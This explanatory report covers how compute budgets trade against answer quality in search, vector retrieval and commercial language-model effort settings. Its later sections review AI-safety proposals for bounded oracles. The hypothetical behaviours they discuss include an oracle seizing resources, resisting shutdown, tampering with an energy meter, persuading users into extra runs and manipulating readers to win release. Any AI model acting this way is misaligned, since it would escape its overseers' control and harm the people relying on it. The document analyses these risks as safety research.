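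*Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes how Watson searched stored texts for hundreds of possible answers, then ran many separate programs to score each one against the evidence. For the clue "In 1594 he took a job as a tax collector in Andalusia," the two leading candidates were Cervantes and Thoreau. A program that compares dates ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817.

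Most of this scoring can run at the same time on different processors. Two hours of work divided evenly among 2,500 processor cores would take 2.9 seconds. The team used slightly more than 2,500 cores and got answers in 3 to 5 seconds. Watson therefore probably did about as much work per question as before, on many more processors. The machine that played on television had 2,880 cores in 90 servers, according to IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion*.

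Watson answered only when its confidence was above a threshold. Ferrucci and colleagues show why the confidence estimates matter by comparing two imaginary systems that would each get 40 percent of the clues right if they answered all of them. One has perfect confidence estimates, so when it answers only half of the clues, it gets 80 percent of those right. The other has meaningless estimates and still gets only 40 percent of its answers right, however few clues it answers.

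In tests in 2010, when Watson answered 70 percent of the clues, it got about 85 percent of those right. Out of 100 clues, that is about 60 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 30 abstentions. More than 85 percent of its answers took 5 seconds or less. Human champions typically answered 40 to 50 percent of the clues and got 85 to 95 percent of those right, but they had to beat two opponents to the buzzer, and Watson had no opponents in these tests. Watson beat two former champions in a televised match in 2011, but Ferrucci and colleagues had already pointed out that one or two games are too few to measure how well a system answers questions.

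### Web search with some servers missing

A web search engine spreads its index over many servers and combines their results, so a few slow servers can delay the whole search. Suppose each server usually answers in 10 milliseconds but takes one second once in 100 requests. A query that needs answers from 100 servers then takes one second 63 percent of the time, because 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

In 2013, Google published measurements from a service of this kind. In 99 percent of cases, a single randomly chosen server finished within 10 milliseconds, 95 percent of the servers finished within 70, and all of them finished within 140. Half of the 140 milliseconds was spent waiting for the slowest 5 percent of servers.

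Google's search engine sometimes replied once it had searched enough of the index, without waiting for every server to finish. Each server held the best result for fewer than one query in 1,000, so leaving out five servers lost the best result for fewer than five queries in 1,000. Google reduced this risk further by keeping important documents on several servers. The search engine could also leave out extras, such as spelling suggestions, if they weren't ready in time.

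Another remedy for slow servers keeps the results complete. If a server hasn't answered after a short delay, the system sends the same request to a second server with a copy of the data and uses whichever reply comes first. Google tested this by reading 1,000 values stored on 100 servers, sending a second request if the first hadn't been answered within 10 milliseconds. The time within which 99.9 percent of the runs finished fell from 1,800 to 74 milliseconds, while the number of requests rose by only 2 percent. This works because both servers would return the same data, but two copies of a language model could give different answers to the same question, and using the first to finish would favour the shorter one.

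### Fetching documents by approximate search

Many AI systems fetch documents before they answer. A neural network turns each document into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get nearby vectors. The system also turns the question into a vector and looks for the k nearest document vectors, where k is often 10 or 100.

Comparing a question with 100 million vectors of 768 numbers each takes about 77 billion multiplications. Most large systems therefore use approximate nearest-neighbour search, which examines only some of the vectors closely. Its usual measure of quality is recall, the share of the true k nearest vectors that it finds.

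One common method sorts the vectors into groups in advance and searches only the groups whose centres are closest to the question. *Filtered Vector Search in a Disaggregated Lakehouse* (2026) reports a test on 11.5 million vectors. Average recall rose from 0.83 when the system searched one group to about 1.0 when it searched ten, and the search took longer with each additional group.

Graph methods, such as HNSW and Microsoft's DiskANN, link each vector to others. The search starts at one vector and follows its links, always continuing from the unexplored vector closest to the question. It stops when further exploring seems unlikely to help, and a setting controls how soon it stops.

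Operators usually adjust these methods until the average recall reaches a target, but many individual queries can still have poor recall. Loh and Lee (2026), in *Per-Query Recall Guarantees for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Dynamic Vector Databases*, tuned three kinds of index to an average recall of 0.99. Between 5 and 19 percent of ordinary queries still fell below 0.99, depending on the index and the data. The share was between 51 and 99.6 percent when the queries differed in kind from the stored data, such as text queries for images, and the index had been tuned without examples of them. Loh and Lee also cite a DiskANN test with an average recall of 0.9 in which 4.8 percent of queries found none of the true nearest vectors.

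Making recall more even across queries can make the slowest searches slower. *Variants of Beam Search for DiskANN* (2026) compares three search methods on 100 million vectors, all set to an average recall of 95 percent. The standard deviation of recall between queries was 6.9 percentage points with the least even method and 5.2 with the most even. But 99.9 percent of searches finished within 17.4 milliseconds with the least even method, compared with 36.7 milliseconds with the most even.

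Whether a missed vector matters depends on the use. If ten documents contain the same fact, a language model can still use that fact when the search misses some of them. But when a service searches for illegal copies of a picture, every copy it misses stays online.

The amount of computation a search needs also depends on how its accuracy is measured. *ANN Search* (2026) compares recall, the share of the true nearest vectors that the search returns, with the ratio of the true nearest distances to the distances of the vectors returned. Recall measures closeness in content, and the distance ratio measures closeness in value. HNSW needed on average 9.4 times as many distance calculations to reach 95 percent recall as to reach 95 percent on the distance ratio.

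### Why good average recall gives no useful worst-case bound

*Worst-case Performance of Popular Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search Implementations* (Indyk and Xu, 2023) presents maps of points on which popular graph methods fail. In one, a tenth of the points form a cluster fairly close to the query. The answer is even closer, but only points in a second, more distant cluster link to it. The search always continues from the closest unexplored point, so it explores the whole first cluster before it tries the second. On maps of up to two million points, the standard version of DiskANN usually found none of the five nearest points until it had searched about 10 percent of the map.

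When DiskANN's links are built by a slower method, the search, with the usual setting, provably returns a point at most about three times as far from the query as the nearest one. The bound on the search time grows exponentially with the data's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the data vary. For ten dimensions, the bound includes a factor of 8¹⁰, or about a billion. The method is also too slow for large collections, taking several hundred hours to build the links for more than 100,000 points.

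*On Worst-Case Guarantees for Graph-Based Vector Search* (Daliri, Daneshvaramoli and colleagues, 2026) proves that the problem affects every standard graph method. The proof uses n vectors at right angles to one another, with lengths a₁ < a₂ < … < aₙ. By Pythagoras, the squared distance between vectors i and j is aᵢ² + aⱼ², so whichever stored vector is the target, the first vector is the closest of the others, the second is next, and so on. The search therefore visits the vectors in the same order every time, with no information about where the target is, and the average number of steps grows in proportion to n. Accepting an approximate answer doesn't help, because the query is itself a stored vector, so its nearest distance is zero and so is any fixed multiple of that distance.

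This example needs as many dimensions as there are vectors, far more than real document vectors have. With far fewer dimensions, Daliri and colleagues prove a weaker lower bound of almost √n steps, and only for searches that stop as soon as they fail to get closer. Their results rule out a useful guarantee for all possible data, but are consistent with the good averages on ordinary data.

Older hashing methods do have such a guarantee. They sort vectors into buckets so that similar ones are likely to share a bucket. The time to find a vector at most twice as far from the query as the nearest one grows like n^(1/4), where n is the number of vectors. Leaving out other factors, that is only about 180 for a billion vectors. But a document at twice the distance may be about something else. Daliri and colleagues also show that graph methods can get a similar guarantee if the graph includes extra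 waypoints that aren't documents.

Loh and Lee guarantee recall itself. When their program builds the index, it rotates all the vectors at random and stores a short code for each. For every query, it works as follows:

1. It calculates exact distances to some promising vectors. The k-th smallest of these distances becomes the search radius.
2. It uses the short codes to rule out vectors that almost certainly lie outside the radius. Because of the random rotation, it can calculate how likely a code is to mislead it.
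3. It calculates exact distances to the remaining vectors and returns the k nearest.

For a recall target τ and a permitted failure probability δ, the guarantee is

P(recall < τ) ≤ δ for every query.

The probability in this guarantee comes from the random rotation, not from a sample of questions. Unlike guarantees based on calibration sets, it therefore still holds when users start asking different questions, as long as the questions don't depend on the rotation. In one set of tests, recall fell below the target in 45 of 4,176,000 trials. A query that fails will probably fail again until the operator rebuilds the index with a new rotation, much as a bad stored sample in BlinkDB affects the same query every time. Searches take on average 2.5 times as long as with HNSW tuned to an average recall of 0.99.

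### Effort settings in commercial models

Companies that sell access to language models mostly let customers choose a level of effort instead of a deadline. OpenAI, Anthropic's *Effort* and Google's *Gemini thinking* describe these settings:

| Company | Effort levels | Default | If the response reaches the token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | up to seven, from "none" to "max", depending on the model | often medium | marked "incomplete", possibly with no visible answer |
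| Anthropic | five, from "low" to "max" | high, but medium for Claude Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | the output stops |
| Google (models up to Gemini 3.8) | up to four, from "minimal" to "high" | often medium | marked "incomplete", with a shortened or empty answer |

The model decides how much to reason about each question at every level, so none of these levels is a budget as this report uses the word. Anthropic calls effort a behavioural signal and "not a strict token budget", and Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* calls its levels relative guidelines. Lower effort can also mean less checking. For instance, Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search or a check at low effort when it has long instructions to follow.

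Customers can set a separate limit on the number of tokens, and the reasoning counts towards it. Google explains that its servers enforce this limit without changing how much reasoning the model attempts. The limit can therefore cut the model off in the middle of its reasoning and, unlike an anytime algorithm, the model is not required to return its best answer so far. The customer still pays for the reasoning. OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first, which would take more than eight minutes to generate at 50 tokens per second.

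Raising the effort setting doesn't always improve answers much. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic advises starting at high effort, which brings most of the gain, and warns that the maximum setting often adds little over the level below it. OpenAI also offers a "pro" mode that uses more computation per answer. Customers can combine this mode with any effort level the model supports.

### Routing between models

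Customers can also send easy questions to a cheaper model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5*, a million output tokens cost $40 with Claude Fable 5.2 and as little as $0.50 with Claude Haiku 5.5. A 10,000-token answer therefore costs 40 cents with Fable and as little as half a cent with Haiku.

Some services choose the model for the user. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router that sent each message to either a fast model or a reasoning model. The router broke down for part of the first day. The models hadn't changed, but Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said the breakdown had made GPT-5 seem much less capable.

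A request can also move to another model for reasons other than difficulty. Anthropic says that if Claude Fable 5.1's safety filters decline a request, the customer can have a different model answer it automatically.

A service's speed can also change. OpenAI sells a faster service at a higher price per token, but according to OpenAI's *Fast mode*, some requests may run at normal speed and price if a customer's traffic grows too quickly. A news site whose readers all start asking about the same event could lose the extra speed just when it needs it. The reply includes a label showing which service level was used, so the customer can find out afterwards.

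### What the companies promise

OpenAI promises that its fast service will be available 99.9 percent of the time. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* also gives a speed target for GPT-5.6 Sol of "99% > 80 tokens per second". The newer GPT-6 models have no speed target. If OpenAI misses a target for an older model, some large customers may get a credit on their bill.

A target in tokens per second doesn't determine when the answer will arrive. At 80 tokens per second, a response of 1,000 tokens takes 12.5 seconds and one of 40,000 tokens takes more than eight minutes.

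The "99 percent" is also weaker than it sounds. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models with similar targets, calculates speed from the median request in each five-minute period. The median apparently has to meet the target in 99 percent of those periods, so up to half the requests in a period could be slower without counting as a miss.

Neither OpenAI's nor Microsoft's list of targets includes a level of accuracy. Anthropic says only that low effort saves many tokens with "some capability reduction", and advises customers to test each effort level on their own questions. A provider can measure speed without knowing what customers ask, but to promise accuracy it would have to know what they will ask and what counts as a right answer, which both vary by customer.

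### Contest time and computing power

Elapsed time reveals little about the work behind an answer. Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, have nine hours over two days to solve six problems. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six, enough for a silver medal, but AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem. People had also translated the problems into a formal language beforehand.

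In 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems within the contest's time limits, which was enough for a gold medal. Both worked from the problems as written in ordinary language, and Google's model explored several possible solutions at once. The results show that AI systems had become much faster at such problems, but neither company published how much computing it had used, so it is unclear whether the systems also needed less of it.

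In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which had been open for about 50 years. The conjecture states that in any network that cannot be split by removing a single link, some collection of closed loops uses every link exactly twice. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem* reports that 64 copies of the model worked in parallel and finished in just under an hour. If all of them worked the whole time, they did about 64 hours of work in total.

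Running 64 copies helps little if they all pursue the same mistaken idea. OpenAI therefore used instructions to keep most copies unaware of which approach currently looked best, and to have other copies check each proposed proof for errors.

The instructions told the model to work for at least eight hours before it could consider giving up, so the hour was not a deadline. An operator who had stopped it after 30 minutes would probably have got nothing. The proof was short and used only known methods. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, suspects that people had tried the obvious approach, seen it fail and moved on, while the model kept trying small variations.

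### Missing failures and chosen settings

Bloom also noted that AI companies attack many open problems at once and report only the successes. Suppose a company tries 200 problems for eight hours each and solves ten. It could publish ten proofs, all found within a working day, while a customer with a new problem of the same kind would have a 5 percent chance of getting one. The proofs would be valid, but outsiders couldn't calculate the success rate without knowing about the 190 failures. Published figures for Watson and Google's search engine have the same limitation, because their operators chose which measurements to publish.

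Records of ordinary use have a different problem, because users choose the settings. Suppose that high effort raises accuracy from 95 to 97 percent on easy questions and from 50 to 70 percent on hard ones. Users mostly choose it for hard questions, so 80 percent of the questions at high effort are hard, but only 10 percent of those at low effort are. Recorded accuracy would then be 90.5 percent at low effort and 75.4 percent at high effort, even though high effort helps with both kinds of question.

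Default effort levels can mislead in a similar way. Claude Opus 5 defaults to high effort and Opus 5.5 to medium, so a customer who switches between them without setting a level changes both the model and the effort, and can't tell which caused a difference in the answers. The controlled experiments on accuracy avoid this by giving one model the same questions at different budgets. A provider could do the same in service by choosing the effort level at random for a small share of requests and checking the answers.

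## Arguments over whether an oracle that accepts good-enough answers is safe

The time limits in these services protect customers from long waits and large bills. In 2012, people discussing what one could safely ask an oracle worried instead that a far more capable system would take whatever resources it needed to improve its answer.

In Stuart_Armstrong's thread, one commenter thought the search for an answer was more dangerous than the question, because an oracle might turn the whole planet into computing hardware to carry it out. James_Miller doubted that even "what is 1+1?" was safe. The system might use every resource it could get to look for a contradiction in the Peano axioms, the standard rules for deriving arithmetic, because a contradiction would undermine the answer 2.

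The fear doesn't depend on the oracle being hostile. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He calls this instrumental convergence. An agent can do more for its goal while it is running, so it has a reason to prevent a shutdown even if it places no value on its own survival. Extra computing power is just as widely useful, whether the task is to shorten a route or predict an election. *Superintelligence 12*, a guide to part of Bostrom's 2014 book, mentions his "Riemann hypothesis catastrophe", in which an AI whose only goal is to settle that hypothesis turns the solar system into computing hardware.

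### Nobody would buy such a machine

Humbug's reply to James_Miller, which ended with the remark about 2–3 percent, was mainly about economics. Humbug argued that if Apple built an oracle, the company would expect many people to have questions, so it wouldn't let the first question use all the available resources. The oracle would use no extra resources on an answer that was already very probably right. Humbug also thought that an oracle needs a good deal of general intelligence to answer questions at all, and that such a system wouldn't interpret "what is 1+1?" as a request to test the foundations of arithmetic.

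This reply doesn't require anyone to solve the problem of giving machines human values. A machine that never stops checking never returns an answer, so it would fail its first test. Engineers would also see earlier, weaker versions waste hours on simple questions, and would fix this long before any version could seize anything. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* said nobody would pay the electricity bill for a machine that never stops optimising. Another suggested telling an AI to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing people or preventing the world from going on as usual. This commenter argued that if the AI can't understand the second half of that instruction, we have no reason to think it understands "make ten paperclips".

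The engineer Eric Drexler developed a broader version of this view. In his 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, he described AI systems as performing services for people "in bounded time with bounded resources". Research and development consists of fairly narrow technical tasks, so AI could gradually take over all human tasks, including the development of better AI, without anyone building a single agent with open-ended goals. Drexler's report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) traces the usual picture of a superintelligence to an idealised model of human decision makers. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* contrasts a service, which delivers a bounded result, with an agent that pursues its goals over an unlimited time. A translation service, for example, has no use for more resources once it has returned the translation. Four years after the report, Drexler wrote in *Reframing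 Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* that its general model fitted reality quite well, although language models had developed very differently from what he had expected.

The economic argument is strongest for easy questions. For hard ones, people sometimes devote a lot of resources to the last bit of certainty. The team that already had the shortest tour of Sweden spent another 14 months proving it was the shortest, and OpenAI told its model to work on the cycle double cover conjecture for at least eight hours before considering giving up. Customers would probably bring an oracle mostly hard questions, so its makers would have a commercial reason to make it persistent. Buyers also limit only the costs they pay themselves. A system that ran its checks on other people's computers would add little to its owner's electricity bill.

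Bostrom replies to the argument about understanding that an AI may know what its makers meant and still act on the goal they programmed. How much this matters depends on how the system gets its goals. A programmer who has to write everything in code must define a paperclip for the first half of the instruction and nearly everything people care about for the second. A system that takes instructions in ordinary language gets both halves the same way, so the commenter's point is much stronger for that kind of system.

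### Being sure that an answer is good enough

Bostrom's paperclip example shows how a limited goal can fail to limit an agent's behavior. Suppose an agent's only goal is for ten paperclips to exist, and it has just made ten. It can't be completely certain that it counted correctly. Checking again would make success slightly more certain, while doing nothing would not.

Suppose an oracle has to find a route within 3 percent of the best one, and it is 99 percent sure that its route meets this standard. If each check removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt, the first adds 0.9 percentage points of certainty, the next 0.09 and the one after that 0.009. The gains never reach zero, so an oracle that maximises the probability of meeting the standard never has a reason to stop checking. Relaxing the standard to 10 percent would only make it more confident at the start. A certificate that the route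 meets the standard would also leave some doubt, because the oracle might have made a mistake in calculating it.

Charging the system for computing would stop the endless checking. If a good route is worth $100 and each check costs 10 cents, the first check is worth 90 cents and the second only 9, so the system should run one check and stop. But the charge has to cover all the computing the system can use. If it finds a free computer, one more check is always worthwhile.

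The designer can also fix the required certainty, so that the system stops once it is 95 percent sure that its route is within 3 percent of the best. A system that is 99 percent sure has already met this requirement and stops, so Bostrom's example no longer applies.

### Satisficers and maximisers

Armstrong argued in a 2011 post, *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, that a system with a fixed target can still be dangerous in how it reaches that target. His satisficer only has to reach a set level of expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of the outcome. With a target of nine paperclips, it can stop when it is 90 percent sure of having made ten, because 0.9 × 10 = 9.

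A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes makes a different one. Therefore

E(U | a maximiser of U exists) ≥ E(U | a satisficer of U exists).

If a satisficer can rewrite its own program, turning itself into a maximiser may be an easier way to reach its target than carrying out a complicated plan as a satisficer. Armstrong concludes that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers, unless their programming very reliably prevents every variant of this self-modification.

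A commenter called BruceyB gave an example in which the switch is the only way to succeed. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and she can turn them down to get ten instead. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so her expected total before the toss is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximiser she would wait for the ten, and her expected total would be (8 + 10)/2 = 9. She therefore rewrites herself as a maximiser before the game starts. (If she could choose a whole strategy in advance, she could simply plan to refuse the nine, which is also what a maximiser would do.)

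Several commenters objected that Armstrong had chosen a poor definition. His satisficer would accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is ten. One could instead count only the first nine paperclips towards the goal and maximise the expected count. Sally would then have no reason to change, since her expected count is 8.5 either way. But this is a maximiser with a cap, and it has Bostrom's problem with checking. A fixed level of certainty avoids both difficulties:

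| Goal | Could it settle for the 10⁻¹⁰⁰ gamble? | Does it stop checking? |
|---|---|---|
| An expected number of at least nine | Yes | Yes |
| The highest expected number, counting at most nine | No, if it can just make nine | No |
| A 95 percent chance of at least nine | No | Yes |

None of these goals restricts how the system achieves it. One commenter thought the main danger was that a satisficer would build a maximiser to help it, which might go on gathering resources after the satisficer had finished. Another expected a satisficer to make only modest demands, because trying to take over the world would provoke resistance and might fail. That is plausible if the system compares plans by their chance of success, but a system that takes the first adequate plan it finds might not compare them at all.

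"Want" in Armstrong's title is too strong in most cases. A satisficer with an adequate plan gains nothing by becoming a maximiser, but it has no reason to avoid becoming one. The argument also requires a system that can rewrite itself or build other systems. It therefore doesn't apply to a route planner that stops at an optimality gap of 3 percent, which is a satisficer but can only exchange links in a tour.

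### A hundred kilowatt-hours

A commenter in the 2012 thread proposed adding a limit to every question, that the oracle must answer it using no more than 100 kilowatt-hours of energy in total. This would run a one-kilowatt processor for 100 hours. Others raised several difficulties:

- Energy never disappears but only spreads out, so someone has to define what counts as "consumed". One commenter thought that this might be as hard as giving an AI good goals in general. The proposer suggested measuring entropy instead, but the other commenter thought it would have the same problem.
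- With 100 kilowatt-hours, the oracle could create a new entity that does the work and brings back the answer. The proposer meant the word "total" to cover this.
- If the total includes such indirect effects, every answer exceeds the limit, because even a tiny action eventually affects more than 100 kilowatt-hours of energy somewhere. If it leaves some of them out, the oracle can use those.
- The oracle might spend resources on verifying that it had kept to the limit, then on verifying the verification, and so on. Somebody replied that for many search methods one can easily calculate an upper bound in advance.

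Most of these problems arise because the oracle has to interpret the limit and make sure it complies. An operator could instead connect the computer to a meter that cuts the power after 100 kilowatt-hours, or stop the program after a fixed number of steps. These cutoffs work however the oracle interprets "consumed". By contrast, a system whose own goal is to stay within 100 kilowatt-hours could always become slightly more certain that it had done so, and tampering with the meter might be an easy way to get a good reading.

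An outside limit on energy use works only if the oracle can't tamper with the meter or use other computers over a network. Even then, if the answer contains instructions for building something, the meter won't count the energy people use to build it. The oracle could also reply that it needs another 100 kilowatt-hours to be sure. Each run would stay within its limit, but the total would depend on how often the oracle could persuade its users to start another run.

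### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, a design that restricts the means an AI uses to pursue its goal. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes how a quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that its designers trust, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from a top fraction q, such as the top 1 percent.

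Let γ(a) be the probability of action a in the trusted distribution. The quantilizer picks a with a probability P(a) of at most γ(a)/q. For any measure of harm c(a) that is never negative, it follows that

Σ P(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ γ(a) · c(a).

With q at 1 percent, the expected harm is at most 100 times that of the trusted distribution, even if nobody knows in advance which actions are harmful.

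Suppose that one in a million pieces of advice from human experts would lead to a disaster. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 1 percent of this advice would then give disastrous advice at most once in 10,000 times. If the quality of the experts' advice is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average is 0.5 for the experts and 0.995 for the quantilizer. A maximiser could add at most 0.005 to this, and it would give disastrous advice every time if that advice scored highest.

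No other method with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected utility. A method that picks some action a with probability above γ(a)/q breaks the limit when only that action is harmful. Expected utility is therefore highest when the top actions get as much probability as the limit allows.

A quantilizer is also unlikely to build a maximising helper if people would hardly ever build one. But if one in 1,000 actions in the trusted distribution would build one, and all of these rank in the top 1 percent, a quantilizer that picks at random from that top 1 percent will build one a tenth of the time.

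The guarantee depends on how safe the trusted distribution is. If human advice led to disaster once in 100 times, a rule that the oracle can be at most 100 times as likely to cause one would allow a disaster every time. More computing power doesn't lower the factor of 100, though it does improve some Bayesian bounds on harm.

Taylor also shows that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If the harms from each answer simply add up, the factor stays at 100. But ten answers might be harmless separately and dangerous together, like ten parts of a computer program. Picking each from its own top 1 percent could make the dangerous combination up to 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, times as likely.

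*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines tasks in which the programmed score leaves out part of what the designer wants. Suppose the missing part can only lower the true result, and lowers it by k points on average in the human demonstrations. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q of those demonstrations then has an average true result of at least its average score minus k/q. Being more selective can weaken this guarantee. If k is 0.2, picking from a top tenth that averages 90 points guarantees an average true result of at least 88, while picking from a top hundredth that averages 98 guarantees only 78.

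The guarantee fails if whatever the score leaves out can raise the true result as well as lower it. For example, half of the demonstrations might be 10 points better than their score and half 10 points worse, so the differences average to zero. If the highest-scoring demonstrations all come from the worse half, the quantilizer's true result will be 10 points below its score. MIRI mentions a similar weakness when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences.

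Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using recordings of people performing them. In one, the programmed score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and a system that maximised this score leaned forward and fell over. In a pinball game, the maximiser trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it scored points indefinitely. The quantilizers got better true results than the maximisers in all three tasks. Compared with imitating all the recordings, the quantilizer that used the top 1 percent did much better with the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks. One of those was pinball, the only task covered by the guarantee. Even there, the guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer, which the trained networks only approximated.

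### An oracle with no reason to influence its readers

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) make the pessimistic assumption that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it, and that being released earns it the highest possible reward. Under these assumptions, an ordinary oracle would give that answer, even with a time limit, if it could find the answer in time.

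Their counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer:

1. Users ask about something that a machine can measure later, such as a share price in three months.
2. The oracle answers. With a small probability, for example 1 percent, a random event called an erasure hides the answer from everyone.
3. Without an erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero. Only then do the users see the answer.
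4. After an erasure, an automatic system waits three months, compares the hidden answer with the actual price and gives the oracle its reward.

The reward is

R = I · S(F, o),

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the true value and o is the answer. S is a scoring rule that makes the expected value of F the best answer, such as −(F − o)². Suppose that the price will be $10 or $20 with equal probability if nobody reads the prediction. Answering $15 then gives an average score of −25, and answering $10 gives −50. A manipulative answer earns nothing extra, because the oracle gets no reward when there are readers to manipulate.

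Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, rewarding it only for the accuracy of predictions that were kept hidden. Publishing a prediction changed the profit to 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 percent of the prediction. For example, a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 when the network published a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones. If the reward had depended on published predictions, the best answer for this company would have been 10.5, because publishing it would have raised the profit from 6 to exactly 10.5 (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5).

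*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) also concludes that a counterfactual oracle has no incentive to make such self-fulfilling predictions. The design suits warnings because users who ask about future dangers want to use the answer to prevent them. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the system's planning model.

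In the original design, the oracle learns only from questions whose answers are erased, so if 1 percent are erased, 500 training examples require about 50,000 questions. It also needs outcomes that a machine can check. It can usefully predict whether a medical treatment will work only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. Users also must not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first could then base its prediction on people reading the second one's answer.

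In the comments on *Oracle paper*, Armstrong's post about this work, a commenter suggested that the oracle should also assume that all its future answers will be erased. Armstrong replied that its predictions would then describe a very unlikely world, full of frustrated users. If each answer has a 1 percent chance of being erased, the chance of three erasures in a row is one in a million.

Another commenter asked whether the oracle could give a manipulative answer every time until somebody read it. Armstrong replied that the reward covers only one question, and that the episode ends before anyone reads the answer. The commenter objected that this assumes the AI will "play nice". Armstrong answered that the designers choose the reward and can train the oracle one episode at a time. The designers do choose the reward, but they would have to test whether training produces a system whose goals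 don't extend beyond the current episode.

### A short list of permitted answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle lets people read every answer but restricts what it can contain. The operators first write a list of answers that they are confident are harmless, such as the names of 32 companies. The oracle names the company whose shares it expects to do best over the next week. At the end of the week, the operators give it a reward of

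(L − r) / (L − 1),

where L is the number of companies and r is the rank of the chosen one. The best company earns 1 and the worst 0. The episode then ends.

An oracle that can only choose one of 32 names conveys five bits of information, even if it computes for a year. A system with a one-second limit could write 200 tokens if it is fast enough, which is plenty for a persuasive message. The time limit restricts the search for an answer but not the answer's effect on its readers.

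Neither design limits how much computing the oracle can use, and both reward better predictions, so Bostrom's argument about resources still applies. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle can affect the world only through its answers. In practice, an operator would have to enforce that restriction separately, along with a limit on computing.

Five bits also can't hold much information. There are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible round trips through 20 cities, so describing one takes 56 bits, or 12 five-bit answers. Splitting a question this way is safe only if the operators can score each part before asking for the next. Otherwise, two oracles could each supply half of a dangerous ten-bit message, or a single oracle whose reward depends on several answers could spread the message across them. Routes are hard to split safely because the first part is hard to score without the rest.

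The low-bandwidth oracle can still make its own predictions come true, since naming a company may lead investors to buy its shares. It works best when announcing the answer doesn't change which answer is best. Some questions, such as which research project is most promising, need a comparison. The operators could fund the oracle's choice and a randomly chosen project, then base the reward on how much better the oracle's choice did.

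### From answers to actions

In *Safe AI from question-answering*, Paul Christiano proposes using an oracle that answers yes-or-no questions to build a system that acts. He assumes that the oracle is never predictably worse than a reference human, meaning that nobody can find a set of questions on which the human would be expected to answer correctly more often. The oracle must also understand questions in mathematical notation or something at least as expressive.

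The agent breaks everything it does into choices between two options. For each choice, it asks the box which option the user would think best after considering the situation at great length, and takes the one the box rates as more probable. Its designers define "the user" through examples of the user's behaviour, and "at great length" through an imaginary environment in which the user could think for a very long time and even develop new sciences. The box predicts the result of this process without anyone running it.

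Christiano proves that if another agent would do better by the user's considered judgement, running that agent would produce questions that it answers correctly more often than the box does. The proof assumes that the user rates outcomes from 0 to 1 and chooses between two options at random, with the difference between their probabilities equal to the difference between their ratings. It then replaces one agent's choices with the other's, one at a time, to express the difference in results as a sum of differences in accuracy.

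This sum also limits the guarantee for a good-enough box. If its accuracy is up to 3 percentage points below the other agent's on each question, 30 choices can lower the final rating by up to 0.9, almost the whole range from 0 to 1. The loss may be much smaller in practice, but accuracy within 3 points on every question doesn't guarantee a good result after many choices.

Christiano's own doubts are mainly about the imaginary user. Nobody can run the long deliberation, so nobody can test whether its definition is sensible or train the box on its results. The imaginary user would also have experiences very unlike ordinary life, and might decide that they are in a simulation and start behaving erratically. Christiano still thinks that a failure would probably be harmless, with the system simply not working, and that success is more likely than a harmful failure.

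### Present language models

Current language models don't clearly maximise anything. Developers train them to predict text and then adjust them with rewards, but a deployed model normally has no explicit utility function and receives no reward for its answers. Reasoning models check too much on trivial questions, but this looks more like a learned behaviour than a calculation that one more check is always worthwhile. The provider's token limit also ends the checking.

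Humbug's and Drexler's arguments apply fairly well to an ordinary chatbot reply. They apply less well when a model works for hours with access to a network and other programs, because a limit on its tokens doesn't cover all the processes it can start elsewhere. Armstrong's formal argument about satisficers doesn't apply directly to a system without a utility threshold, but its practical point still holds. Telling such an agent that a good-enough result will do gives it a reason to stop early but doesn't specify which methods are acceptable.

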